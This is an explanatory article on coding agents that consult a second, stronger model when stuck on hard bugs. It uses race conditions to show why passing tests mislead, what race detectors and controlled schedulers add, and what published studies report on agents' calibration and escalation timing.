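# Coding agents that consult a second, stronger model on hard bugs

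## How a coding agent calls a second model

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it finishes a task. Some coding agents can also pause to ask another language model that reasons better, or just differently, and then use its answer to continue. Developers mostly save this for hard problems, such as a design choice that much else depends on or a bug that remains after several attempted fixes. The coding agent Amp made the pattern known in July 2025 with the announcement *Oracle*, which introduced a tool of the same name. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its version the advisor, and some research papers use the term expert.

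The main agent (the "executor" in Anthropic's documents) works on the user's task and makes the edits. The second model is the model it calls, and a consultation is one call and its answer.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works with its model. The agent assembles a prompt containing its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as list a directory or run a command. The model can't run anything itself, so the agent carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back. The model then generates its next step from the longer prompt. A single turn can contain hundreds of these rounds.

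Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, typically handles a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

The transcript is the growing record of instructions, model output, tool calls and results. Claude Code saves it to a plain-text file during the session so that a user can rewind or resume later. When debugging, the model has little else to work from. Its weights, the billions of numbers that encode its general knowledge of programming, were fixed in training and don't change during a session. If a fact about the bug isn't in the transcript, the model has to find it with a tool call or guess.

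The transcript has to fit in the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (roughly, fragments of words) the model can handle in one request, input and output combined. File contents, command output and abandoned attempts all take up room. As the window fills, the agent compacts the conversation by replacing it with a shorter version, which can lose early details. If a bug shows up in one run out of fifty, a lost detail could be the log line needed to diagnose it.

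A coding agent can save room in its context window by starting a sub-agent, a separate agent run with its own context window, for one piece of work. The sub-agent can search an entire repository and return only its findings. Beyang Liu of Amp compared it to a subroutine in a November 2025 talk, written up as AI Engineer's *Amp Code*. Liu argued that an agent that reads widely before it edits may have too little room left to finish the change, while one told to read less may keep trying the same unsuccessful fix, which Liu called the "doom loop". Sub-agents usually start with an empty transcript, though Claude Code can also start one with a copy of the conversation so far.

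A simpler remedy to try before calling a second model is to raise the first model's reasoning effort, a setting for how much it works through a problem before it answers. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that at higher effort the model also reads more files, checks more of its work and gets further through a task before returning to the user. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort on the 50 hardest tasks of FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, with maximum effort costing about three and a half times as much.

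Hallie's rule of thumb is to raise the effort if the model skipped a file or never ran the tests, and to pick a more capable model if it had all the relevant context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. This advice is for a person choosing settings. An agent that consults a stronger model applies the second half of the rule in the middle of a task, for one question, and the original model does the rest.

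### One call, step by step

Suppose a coding agent consults a second model about a test that fails about one run in twenty. The cause, which nobody has found yet, is a race condition, a bug that appears only when concurrent operations run in certain orders.

1. The main agent runs the test until it fails, reads the code and adds a short delay before the check. The test passes a few times and then fails again.
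2. The main agent tries a second fix, a lock around one of the writes. The failure comes back. Both attempts and all their output now sit in the transcript.
3. The main agent's model generates another tool call. This time the tool is the second model, which appears in the same list as the file editor and the command line.
4. The surrounding program, or the provider's server, sends the problem to the second model. Depending on the product, that means the full transcript or a question that the main agent has written.
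5. The main agent waits while the second model works.
6. An answer comes back as text, in the place where a command's output would normally go. It might point out that another thread reads the value before it takes the lock, so that the read has to move inside the lock too.
7. The main agent's model generates its next step from a transcript that now includes this advice. It edits the file and runs the test again, ideally a few hundred times.

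Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documents the same mechanics for Claude. The main agent's model calls the advisor "like any other tool", and its output pauses while the server runs the second model separately, all within a single request. The server passes on only the second model's advice, not its reasoning. If the call fails, for example because the second model is overloaded or the transcript is too long for its context window, the main agent receives an error code instead of advice and continues without it.

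Amp's oracle is a read-only sub-agent, while Anthropic's advisor has no tools at all. In both designs, the main agent makes every edit. The second model's advice is added to the transcript alongside the test logs and earlier failed fixes, but the main agent's next step doesn't have to follow it.

### Orchestration, routing and switching

The more familiar way to combine an expensive model with cheaper ones is to put the expensive one in charge. As the orchestrator, it splits a task into pieces, hands them to worker agents and merges their results. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes how Codex can start several agents in parallel, wait for all of them and return one consolidated response. The sample prompt for a code review assigns a separate agent to each concern, such as security, bugs, race conditions and flaky tests. Users can choose a model for each agent. In one sample configuration, GPT-5.4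 reviews the code and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini checks documentation. A run with several agents uses more tokens than a comparable run with one, because each agent does its own model and tool work.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) presents consultation as the reverse of this pattern. The smaller model runs the task from start to finish and "escalates without decomposition, a worker pool, or orchestration logic". This seems to suit a race condition better, at least at first, because splitting up a job requires some idea of where it divides, and someone debugging an intermittent failure often doesn't know which half of the program to look in. A code review is easy to split because it covers a list of separate concerns.

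A router also decides which model does each task, but it decides before the work starts. For example, the orchestration tool Bernstein labels each task low, medium or high in complexity and by default sends these to Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, three Claude models in rising order of capability and price, according to its *Cost optimization* page. According to an episode of the podcast SuperDataScience on Anthropic's advisor, the drawback of such a router is the engineering work needed to build it. For hard bugs, the bigger problem seems to be that the router has to judge difficulty before anyone has tried the task. Bernstein's table of use cases puts "test fixes" in the cheapest tier, next to formatting, and an intermittent test failure looks like any other test fix until somebody has tried to fix it. A user can override the label for any task but must suspect in advance that the task is hard,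 whereas a main agent that can consult a stronger model can try the task first and ask for help if it fails.

A user who notices that the agent is stuck can also change its model by hand, though this requires someone to be watching. In Claude Code, the command is `/model`, and the new model handles every request from then on, including routine edits, until the user changes it back. Each switch also costs money. Providers keep a prompt cache, a stored copy of the computation already done on a transcript, so that users pay the full input price only for the new part of each request. Martin explains that each cache is specific to one model, and Bolin lists changing models as one cause of cache misses in Codex. The new model therefore has to process the entire conversation from the beginning.

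Consulting a second model leaves the main agent's cache intact, according to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, although the second model still has to process the conversation itself. The same page describes `opusplan`, a halfway arrangement that uses Opus while the user is in planning mode and then switches to Sonnet to carry out the plan. This suits work where planning is the hard part, but a race condition tends to surface later, when tests fail intermittently and the session has already switched to Sonnet.

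### Why not run the stronger model throughout

Sometimes the stronger model should do the whole job. Anthropic recommends changing the main model instead of adding an advisor when every turn needs the strongest model. It also sees little use for an advisor on short tasks with little to plan.

The usual reason to consult a stronger model rather than run it throughout is price. Most steps in a long session are mechanical, such as opening a file or rerunning a test, and running the stronger model throughout means paying its higher rate for all of them. In a consultation, the stronger model reads the transcript and writes a short piece of advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens of text according to Anthropic, while the cheaper model produces everything else. Anthropic expects this to cost less than running the stronger model throughout, which seems plausible for ordinary work. The savings are less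 clear on hard work. Hallie points out that a smaller model near the limit of its ability uses many iterations, and that a larger one can reach the same result in fewer steps and sometimes for less money in total. This could happen with a stubborn concurrency bug.

Waiting time also matters. Amp reported in *GPT-5.4, The New Oracle* that its oracle's mean latency fell from about 6.7 minutes to about 4.9 when it switched models in March 2026. A developer can tolerate a wait of that length once or twice in an afternoon of debugging. The figure covers a whole consultation rather than one step of the loop, so it overstates how slow the same model would be as the main agent. Amp described the oracle's first model, OpenAI's o3, as only "slightly slower" than Claude Sonnet 4, which ran the main agent at the time. But small delays add up over hundreds of steps, and Liu said in the AI Engineer talk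 that one reason to keep the slow reasoning separate is to keep the main agent responsive.

One reason to consult a stronger model rather than make it the main agent is that some models reason well but act less readily. Amp found o3 impressive at debugging and reviewing but "less suited for day-to-day agentic coding". It then tried GPT-5 as an experimental main model for some weeks in 2025 and reached a similar verdict. Amp's *GPT-5 Oracle* praises the model's planning and debugging but calls it "less proactive, less likely to jump over that last hurdle" than Sonnet. Amp ended the experiment and made GPT-5 the oracle. This kind of consultation lets a more persistent model carry out the fix after the stronger one has diagnosed the bug.

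This reason has weakened more than the other two. Amp's *The Dial* describes how, by July 2026, Amp had one mode in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the code and Claude Fable reviewed it, and another in which they swapped roles. Amp has since retired that set of modes. Once either model can do either job, "the stronger model" no longer describes the adviser well, and the case for using two models has to rest on price or on their making different mistakes.

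Adding a second model does not guarantee better results, which depend on when the main agent calls it and whether the main agent uses the answer. The early evidence on whether two models together beat one working alone was mostly anecdotal. In the AI Engineer talk, Liu estimated that when the main agent was stuck on a difficult bug, the oracle found the underlying issue about four times out of five. This was an impression from Liu's own debugging, with no record of how often the main agent would have found the issue alone, given a few more minutes.

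## Why passing tests mislead an agent that is hunting a race condition

A coding agent usually reruns the tests to decide whether it has fixed a bug. This works for a bug that makes a test fail every time. With a race condition, the test passes most of the time anyway, so a pass after an edit is weak evidence that the edit did anything.

Suppose several workers take jobs from a shared list, and each job should run exactly once. In Go, a language common in server software, the code might look like this:

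```go
func claim(job *Job, worker string) {
    if job.owner == "" {      // check
        job.owner = worker    // claim
        run(job)
    }
}
```

Workers A and B reach the same job at about the same moment. Each worker checks before it claims, but nothing controls how A's steps fall relative to B's, which leaves six possible orderings. (A worker that finds the job taken skips its claim.)

| Order of the steps | Who runs the job |
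|---|---|
| A checks, A claims, B checks, B skips | A |
| B checks, B claims, A checks, A skips | B |
| A checks, B checks, A claims, B claims | both |
| A checks, B checks, B claims, A claims | both |
| B checks, A checks, A claims, B claims | both |
| B checks, A checks, B claims, A claims | both |

In four of the six, both workers check before either one claims. Both find the job free, and it runs twice.

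A test rarely hits any of the four bad orderings out of six, because the scheduler, the part of the operating system or language runtime that decides which thread runs when, doesn't choose evenly among them. It typically lets a thread run for thousands of instructions before switching, and the check and the claim are next to each other, so one worker nearly always finishes both before the other starts. Real code also has more steps. Two threads with 20 steps each can interleave in C(40,20) ways, about 1.4 × 10¹¹. A machine that tried a thousand new orderings a second would need more than four years to try them all, and rerunning a test mostly repeats a few common ones.

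### How many passing runs are enough

If the bug appears in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, a patch that does nothing passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the double claim appears in 1 run in 200, and the test passes 50 times in a row after the agent edits the code. With a useless patch, this would still happen about 78% of the time (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78).

To catch a useless patch 95% of the time, the agent needs enough runs to push that probability down to 5%:

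(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1/200 this gives 598 runs, and dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answer. But the 95% applies to one patch, and an agent in a loop may try many. If it tests ten useless patches 598 times each, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes every run, and the agent will probably stop there.

A patch that makes a race condition rarer without fixing it is harder to catch than one that has no effect. Adding a log line or a short delay can do this by shifting the timing so that the bad orderings come up less often. If a patch makes the double claim ten times rarer, so that it happens in 1 run in 2,000, the patch passes all 598 runs 74% of the time. At that rate, a service that runs this code a million times a day would still fail about 500 times a day.

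| Failure rate with the patch in place | Chance of passing 50 runs | Chance of passing 598 runs | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | almost none | 29 |
| 1 in 200 | 78% | 5% | 598 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 98% | 74% | 5,990 |

The top row shows why stress testing helps. If the agent can make the unpatched code fail in 10% of runs, for example by starting more workers or adding random pauses, then 29 clean runs are enough to rule out a useless patch. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University suggest running small concurrency tests millions of times or more, on different cores and with different compiler optimizations. The agent has to measure the failure rate before it edits anything, because the formula needs that rate as p.

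Even under stress, a partial fix that makes the failure ten times rarer has a 75% chance of passing 29 runs. But stress reduces the number of runs needed to rule out that fix from 5,990 to 299, which a fast test can finish in minutes.

### When each run is a deployment

All of this assumes that the failure can occur in a test. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows Claude Code through eight database incidents in a system that sends marketing messages. Five of them depended on concurrency, and in all five the agent started with a wrong cause or a wrong fix. It got two of the other three right the first time, and in the third its first fix treated only the symptom. The five concurrency failures appeared only under production load, so the agent had to ship each guess and watch what happened. Each guess took about twelve minutes to go through the delivery pipeline,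 which makes 598 repetitions impractical.

One of these incidents closely resembles the job-claiming bug. The code read rows from a queue and updated them later, and another process deleted some of them in between. The agent first blamed a real but unrelated problem from weeks earlier and began its search in the wrong environment. The eventual fix was a single database statement that updates a row only if it is still pending, so the check and the write became one step.

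In another incident, the application's log cut off the database's deadlock report, so the agent could tell that one process was waiting for a lock but not which process held it. Unable to remove the cause, the agent added a retry to let the program survive the deadlock, with a code comment explaining why this was safe. The retry was actually unsafe, because it threw away uncommitted work.

Pinto's explanation is that code shows which orderings are possible but not which one occurred. In all five concurrency incidents the agent lacked some evidence from production, such as a live view of the locks, and in four it also made a reasoning error. Pinto directed the agent and classified the incidents alone, so the categories are one person's judgment. An open-weights DeepSeek model served most of the calls, and Pinto can't say whether a stronger model would have avoided the errors. A stronger model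 might well have known that the retry was unsafe, but it couldn't have read the missing half of the deadlock report.

### What a race detector finds

Tools can supply some of the missing evidence. *DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber uses Go's built-in race detector, which relies on the ThreadSanitizer library. The compiler adds a check to memory accesses, and the library tracks which operations have a guaranteed order as the program runs. For example, unlocking a lock always happens before the next locking of the same lock, and sending a message happens before receiving it. The detector reports a data race when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and no chain of these guarantees puts one access before the other. The report lists the source lines of both accesses and the function calls that led to them.

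The detector's big advantage is that it can report a race even when the test passes. Suppose A claims the job and B then finds it taken. The job runs once and the test passes, but A's write and B's read have no lock between them, so the detector can still report the pair. A bug that causes 1 failure in 200 runs may produce a report in most runs.

The detector checks only the code that runs, in the orderings that occur during the run. Uber's test runs find 5 to 15 new data races a day across about 100 million lines of Go, and some of these are in old code that happened to run in a new ordering.

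A more serious gap is that many race conditions aren't data races. Given a report about `job.owner`, an agent might write this patch:

```go
job.mu.Lock()
free := job.owner == ""       // check
job.mu.Unlock()
if free {
    job.mu.Lock()
    job.owner = worker        // claim
    job.mu.Unlock()
    run(job)
}
```

Every access now happens under the lock, so the detector reports nothing. But the other worker can still take the lock between the check and the claim, so all four bad orderings are still possible. The correct patch takes the lock before the check and releases it after the claim, which leaves only the two good orderings. An agent that relies on the tests and the detector can't tell these two patches apart unless it happens to hit the rare failure. Otherwise, it has to work out that the check and the claim must happen under a single hold of the lock.

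One of Uber's bugs shows the same thing in real code. A parent thread started 100 workers, waited for them to finish and then read a map they had filled. The detector's evidence pointed to the map, where a lock would be the obvious patch. The mistake was that each worker added itself to the count of running workers only after it had started, so the parent could stop waiting too early. A lock would have ended the data race, but the parent could still have read a half-filled map. Uber's tool fixed the bug by counting each worker before it starts.

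### Replaying and controlling the order

A tool that saves every scheduling decision during a run can force the same decisions again. Someone has to catch the failure once while recording, but after that, a bug that appeared once in 200 runs appears in every replay. Elastic's *Concurrency bugs in Lucene* describes tracking down an intermittent bug in the search library Lucene this way, using a Java testing tool called Fray. Replay helps greatly with diagnosis, since an agent can add log lines and look again, but it helps less with confirming a fix. The recording covers only one ordering out of billions, and a patch that changes the program's steps may make the old recording impossible to follow.

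A controlled scheduler can search for a thread order that triggers the bug by choosing which thread runs next at each important step, such as an access to shared memory or a lock. *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheduler of this kind, designed for Java programs that are already free of data races, so it is a natural next step after a data race detector.

The simplest strategy is to pick a random thread at every step. Probabilistic concurrency testing is more sophisticated. It gives each thread a random priority, always runs the highest-priority thread that can proceed, and lowers the running thread's priority at a few random points. Its inventors proved in 2010 that a single run triggers a bug with probability at least 1/(n × kᵈ⁻¹), where n is the number of threads, k is the total number of steps and d is the number of ordering constraints the bug needs. The double claim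 needs two constraints: A checks before B claims, and B checks before A claims. With two threads of 20 steps each, the chance is at least 1 in 80 per run, even though there are 1.4 × 10¹¹ possible orderings. At that rate, 239 clean runs are enough for 95% confidence.

A scheduler that sets the order itself also catches most partial fixes. An extra delay changes the timing but not the set of possible orderings, so it does little to hide the bug from such a scheduler. The 1 in 80 figure holds for any patch that leaves the bad orderings possible and doesn't add many steps.

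Controlled schedulers can still miss race conditions, because they run the program on the inputs they're given and need a visible failure. A job that runs twice doesn't crash anything, for example, so the test has to count the runs. *CIR+CVN* (2026) notes that dynamic tools in general can expose a failing schedule but "do not rule out unexplored interleavings".

### Putting the agent in charge of the scheduler

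*REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) combines the two kinds of help. Its agent reads the code and a log of which threads accessed which variables, then proposes an ordering that should make the program fail. A controlled scheduler tries to force that ordering and reports whether it occurred and whether the program failed.

Their main example comes from SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. The engine keeps a locked table of compiled code blocks and a separate flag that records whether the table has anything in it. When the flag is false, the engine skips a safety check on memory accesses. A thread that removes the last block releases the lock before it clears the flag. If another thread adds a block in that gap, the first thread still clears the flag, and the next bad memory access crashes the process. As in the job-claiming code, a thread acts on an outdated check.

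The agent's first plan was to have the second thread add its block just before the first thread cleared the flag. The scheduler produced this ordering in every run, but nothing crashed. The agent worked out that the second thread was adding another block straight afterwards, which repaired the flag before anything read it. Its second plan also required the second thread to be in the middle of its memory accesses at the time, and this crashed the engine. With ordinary testing, the agent would have seen only that the first attempt passed, and couldn't have told whether the ordering was harmless or had never happened.

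On 52 small programs with one bug each, REINS found 48 of the bugs and the best conventional scheduler found 47, so the agent added very little. But REINS tried at most about 100 schedules, while the others needed thousands on the hard programs. On larger programs with 1,500 injected bugs, it found 769 and the best rival found 731. It also found six previously unknown bugs in two Mozilla projects, and the developers have confirmed and fixed three.

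A smaller experiment separates the contributions. It used five versions of a video encoder with 100 injected bugs in total, and all its agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Configuration | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Full system | 68 |
| Without reading the source code | 56 |
| Plain agent with the scheduler | 46 |
| Without observations from real runs | 41 |
| Random scheduling, no agent | 30 |

Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the smaller gaps between them may not mean much. Still, removing the observations hurt performance the most, which fits Pinto's account of what agents lack. Fewer than one in five of the 159 hypotheses that the full system chose to test led it to a bug. An agent that edited the code for each hypothesis without testing it first would mostly have been changing code it couldn't show was broken.

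REINS is expensive to run. On the larger programs, it used between 5.7 million and 153 million input tokens per target, although about 90% of them were cheap reads from the prompt cache. It makes sense to run random scheduling first, because it costs almost nothing by comparison and every bug it found in the video encoder was also among the agent's 68.

### How well models reason about races

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, gave 14 models short C programs and asked whether each had a particular kind of defect. For data races there were 50 programs with a race and 50 without. The models answered without extended reasoning and couldn't run anything. The scores for six of them, in percent, were:

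| Model | Races detected | Races detected, programs over 100 lines | Race-free programs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 93.8 | 99.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5 | 100 | 92.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.5 | 93.8 | 99.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.5 | 15.6 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.0 | 0 | 97.0 |

The longer group contains only a handful of programs, but the split between the top three and bottom three models is clear. An agent running on one of the bottom three would gain a lot by asking one of the top three. Asking Opus would not improve Sonnet's detection, though Opus raised fewer false alarms.

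Bayer and colleagues also had Opus 4.7 classify the wrong answers. In about half of the missed races, the answering model overlooked the path that leads to the race. In 35%, it spotted the race but argued that it was harmless. A reviewer would at least find the right ordering in those answers, despite the wrong conclusion.

Models do worse when they have to locate the race, as a debugging agent must. *DRPBench* tests whether models can identify the variable and line involved, across 1,003 programs with 549 known races. The best of 15 models, Gemini 3 with reasoning turned on, reached an F1 score of 74.89%, and most scored under 60%. F1 combines the share of races found with the share of reports that are correct. One common weakness was unusual synchronization code, such as a hand-built lock. Models released since then may well do better.

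Both models and tools are also weak on bugs caused by memory reordering. Processors and compilers may reorder memory operations, so that one thread's writes appear to another thread in a different order from the one in the code. In *Assessing Large Language Models in Verifying Concurrent Programs*, Jain and Purandare found that GPT-5 was the best of their models at detecting concurrency bugs when no such reordering was allowed, but every model struggled when it was. A scheduler that runs one thread at a time, like the one in REINS, doesn't produce these reorderings, so the remaining option is to run the test many times on real hardware.

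The largest trial of automated repair is of Uber's tool, Dr.Fix. It starts from a race detector's report and extracts the code around the race, keeping only the parts that matter for concurrency. It then looks up a similar race among 272 that Uber's experts had already fixed, and gives a language model the old fix and the new bug. If the tests then pass 1,000 times with the detector on, a developer reviews the patch. Over 18 months, Dr.Fix produced patches for 224 of 404 races, and developers accepted 193 of the patches.

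They rejected some of the others as incorrect even though the tests had passed. Behrang and colleagues call a clean set of runs "necessary, but not a sufficient condition", though they have found it a reliable indicator. If a patched bug still caused a visible failure in 1 run in 2,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 runs. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the detector, which can report a race even when no run visibly fails.

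Uber also tested Dr.Fix with two models on 403 past races. It fixed 65.8% with GPT-4o and 73.5% with o1-preview, a reasoning model that came out four months later. One race that only o1-preview fixed occurred when a deadline expired and the parent thread stopped waiting for its child, a path that is easy to forget. But removing the example fixes made a bigger difference than changing the model, and lowered the GPT-4o rate to 47%. These percentages count a race as fixed if the patch passed the tests, so they are probably somewhat too high for every version.

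### One model or two

No published experiment seems to compare a model working alone with one that consults another on race conditions. Uber's comparison replaced one model with another rather than having one consult the other. REINS used a single model throughout, and the detection benchmarks score each model alone. DAPLab's *ConcurBugBench* will test whether agents can find, trigger and repair about 200 real concurrency bugs, but it was still under development in July 2026.

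The advice to call a stronger model for race conditions therefore rests on experience. In July 2026 Amp recommended its second-highest mode for concurrency and for "bugs where a subtle miss is expensive", though it takes about twice as long, but published no measurements to support this. In *How to use Oracle to find and fix bugs in your code*, Tanner recommends Amp's oracle for race conditions and for intermittent bugs that are hard to reproduce. In Tanner's example, a task-tracking program sometimes miscounts when many people use it at once. The oracle lists the likely causes, and the main agent fixes them and writes a test script, which passes. The tutorial doesn't give a failure rate for the original code, so a reader can't work out how many passes would be good evidence that the fix worked.

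## When the agent asks for help

The user can request a call to the stronger model, the main agent's model can decide to make one, or the surrounding program can force one. The program may follow a rule such as "after two failed fixes" or make the call at fixed points in every task. One research system learns from past tasks when a call is worth its price. The choice of trigger matters more for race conditions than for most bugs, because many triggers depend on a visible failure and tests usually pass despite a race condition.

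### When the user asks

When Amp launched the oracle in 2025, it mostly let users decide when the agent should consult it. Amp avoided encouraging oracle calls in the system prompt, the standing instructions for the main agent's model, because unneeded calls would have cost users money and taken extra time. Instead, users told the agent to consult the oracle. One of Amp's sample prompts names the files that contain a bug and the command that triggers it, then asks the agent to use the oracle as much as possible. Codex was stricter in June 2026 and, according to OpenAI, started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked for them.

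A user often knows something the agent doesn't, for example that the same bug came back last month after a colleague tried to fix it. But the user has to be watching, as with switching models by hand. A blanket request for help at the start of a task only partly solves this, since the main agent still has to decide when to consult the stronger model.

### When the main agent decides

By default, Anthropic lets the main agent's model decide when to ask for help. Anthropic says the model consults the advisor when it "hits a decision it can't reasonably solve", so it first has to recognize such a decision. In *Advisor*, a guide for developers, Avilla (2026) warns that this is risky because a mid-tier model is cheap to run until it reaches the one decision that needed more judgment, and by then it has already committed to an approach.

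Without further instructions, the main agent tends to call the advisor too rarely on coding tasks, according to Anthropic. As a remedy, the company tested having the program add a short message before the agent's second response if the agent hasn't called the advisor in its first. The message tells the agent to call now if the task involves a non-obvious design decision or a failure mode it hasn't ruled out.

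This reminder raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet's, and slightly lowered Opus's. Sonnet called the advisor immediately in 74% of the attempts that included the reminder, compared with 98% for Haiku 4.5, but the extra calls didn't help Sonnet solve more tasks.

One possible reason is that the calls came too early. The advisor sees only the transcript, which may contain little by the second response. On workloads where the first call normally came at the seventh response or later, adding the reminder at the second response was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic's explanation is that a call made with little context can replace a better-timed one later. It recommends measuring when the agent usually makes its first call and scheduling the reminder after that.

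Anthropic also publishes a longer prompt that lays out the timing for coding tasks, and aims for two or three calls per task:

- **After orientation.** The agent finds and reads the relevant files, then calls the advisor before it edits anything or settles on an interpretation.
- **When stuck.** The agent calls if errors keep recurring or the results don't fit, and also if it is considering a change of approach.
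- **Before declaring the task done.** The agent saves its work first, because the session could end while the advisor is still running.

If an agent follows this schedule on the job-claiming bug from the previous section, the transcript at the first call contains the `claim` function and perhaps one failed run. That may be enough for a strong model to notice that the check and the claim are separate steps. The agent makes the last call after it has a patch and 50 passing runs, and the advisor could then point out that a useless patch would usually pass 50 runs too. The agent makes this call even if nothing looks wrong, whereas it makes the "when stuck" call only if it sees a failure.

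Anthropic's prompt describes the first call as the most valuable one, because the agent hasn't yet settled on an approach. The company gives no separate measurements for the three moments, so this is its judgment rather than a test result.

### Why an agent misjudges its own progress

A model that calls for help when it expects to fail needs a reasonable estimate of its chances. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real software projects. One agent attempted each task, and another agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. After reading the finished patch, the estimating agents were far too optimistic:

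| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A bigger problem than overconfidence is that the estimates barely separate the tasks that will succeed from those that will fail. Overconfidence alone would be easy to correct, because if a model always overestimated by 40 points, the program could subtract 40. Kaddour and colleagues measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5. Estimates made after the patch was finished scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, in the order of the table.

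An agent deciding whether to consult needs an estimate of its chance of success in the middle of the task, so the experiment also collected estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Confidence usually fell as the work went on, but it fell about as much on tasks the agent solved as on tasks it failed. Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. If each agent called the advisor whenever its estimate was below 50%, Opus would call on most tasks by the late stages, including those that were going well, while Gemini would rarely call.

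In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the working model itself to estimate its chance of success after every tool call, on 499 tasks from the easier SWE-bench Verified. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. They gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on those they went on to fail, so their estimates were most informative early in the task but less informative by the end than at the start. Models with extended reasoning did no better than those without.

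Claude's confidence rose during a task in one study and fell in the other. The studies used different Claude models and different tasks, and only Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work how confident it was. Either way, a confidence estimate made late in a task is a poor trigger for asking for help.

Showing a model its past failures may not solve this either. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, each model received nine job offers in a row and could do about half of the jobs. If it accepted a job, it gained a dollar for success or lost a dollar for failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down roughly half of the offers, which raised its profits, but it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. A coding agent with a record of its failures might likewise ask for help more often without getting better at judging when it needs it.

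Even a perfect estimate of success wouldn't be quite the right trigger. What matters is how much the advice would change the outcome. If the agent has probability q₀ of solving the task alone and q₁ with advice, and a consultation costs a fraction c of what a solved task is worth, the call pays when

q₁ − q₀ > c

An agent's confidence estimates only q₀, not how much advice would help. In Pinto's deadlock incident, an agent could correctly expect to fail and still gain little from advice, because the log was incomplete. Another agent might be confident in a faulty patch that splits the check and the claim into two locked sections, when a short comment from the advisor would be enough for the agent to fix it.

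Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a related case in which the weaker model can, at each moment, continue or hand over the whole task. Under an independence assumption about the signals the model receives, Shaikh proves that the best policy is to hand over when the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold that changes over time. The estimate has to come from past runs with known outcomes, as a raw measure of the model's uncertainty about its next words isn't enough.

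The point at which a model escalates also varies unpredictably. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares models on yes-or-no predictions that they could either answer or pass on, and reports a gap of 38 percentage points between the implicit thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two models from the same family. This fits Anthropic's finding that one reminder had three different effects on three Claude models. On the prediction task, decisions were close to optimal when models used extended reasoning and were told the costs, but a yes-or-no prediction is much simpler than a debugging session.

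Asking a narrower question can work better. In *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small model reports after every step whether it is making progress. If it isn't, a larger model takes over for a few steps, and for longer if the trouble continues. On 289 web research questions, the small model alone got 18.3% right and the large model alone got 34.6%. The combination got 33.9%, compared with 22.3% for a system that picked one of the two models at random at each step.

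Gao and colleagues found that the small model wrongly reported progress about 3% of the time in this setup and 7% in another, and it usually corrected the mistake at the next step. Accuracy fell to 31.8% when the model checked only every five steps. But the large model was much more involved than it would be in an occasional consultation. It planned every task, and control passed between the models on about 45% of steps. The tasks also didn't involve coding, where a lack of progress can be harder to notice than in a web search that finds nothing, because 50 runs can pass after a useless patch.

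A cheaper option is to have the same model look for bugs in its patch before it estimates the chance that the patch is correct. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, this cut the share of failing patches with an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%. For example, a reviewer asked to judge a one-line patch that later failed gave it an 85% chance. When asked to find problems, the reviewer found that a later function would drop the new field, and lowered its estimate to 25%. Looking for bugs first seemed to make Claude's and Gemini's estimates somewhat better at separating good patches from bad, but it only lowered GPT's estimates for good and bad patches alike.

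### Rules and checkpoints

A rule can have the agent ask for help after a set number of failed fixes, instead of relying on the agent to judge when it is stuck. Oh My OpenCode, an open-source add-on for the coding agent OpenCode, has a read-only second model called the oracle. In an example from *Oracle: Consultant*, a guide to the add-on, the main agent tries two fixes, and the tests fail after each. The oracle then analyzes the problem from scratch, and the main agent applies its recommendation. The guide advises against calling the oracle on a first attempt, which keeps the cost of fixing easy bugs low.

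The rule applies to repeated failures "on the same bug" (*Agent Settings*), so something still has to judge whether two failures have the same cause. In Oh My OpenCode, the main agent's model seems to make this judgment. It receives the rule as an instruction in its prompt.

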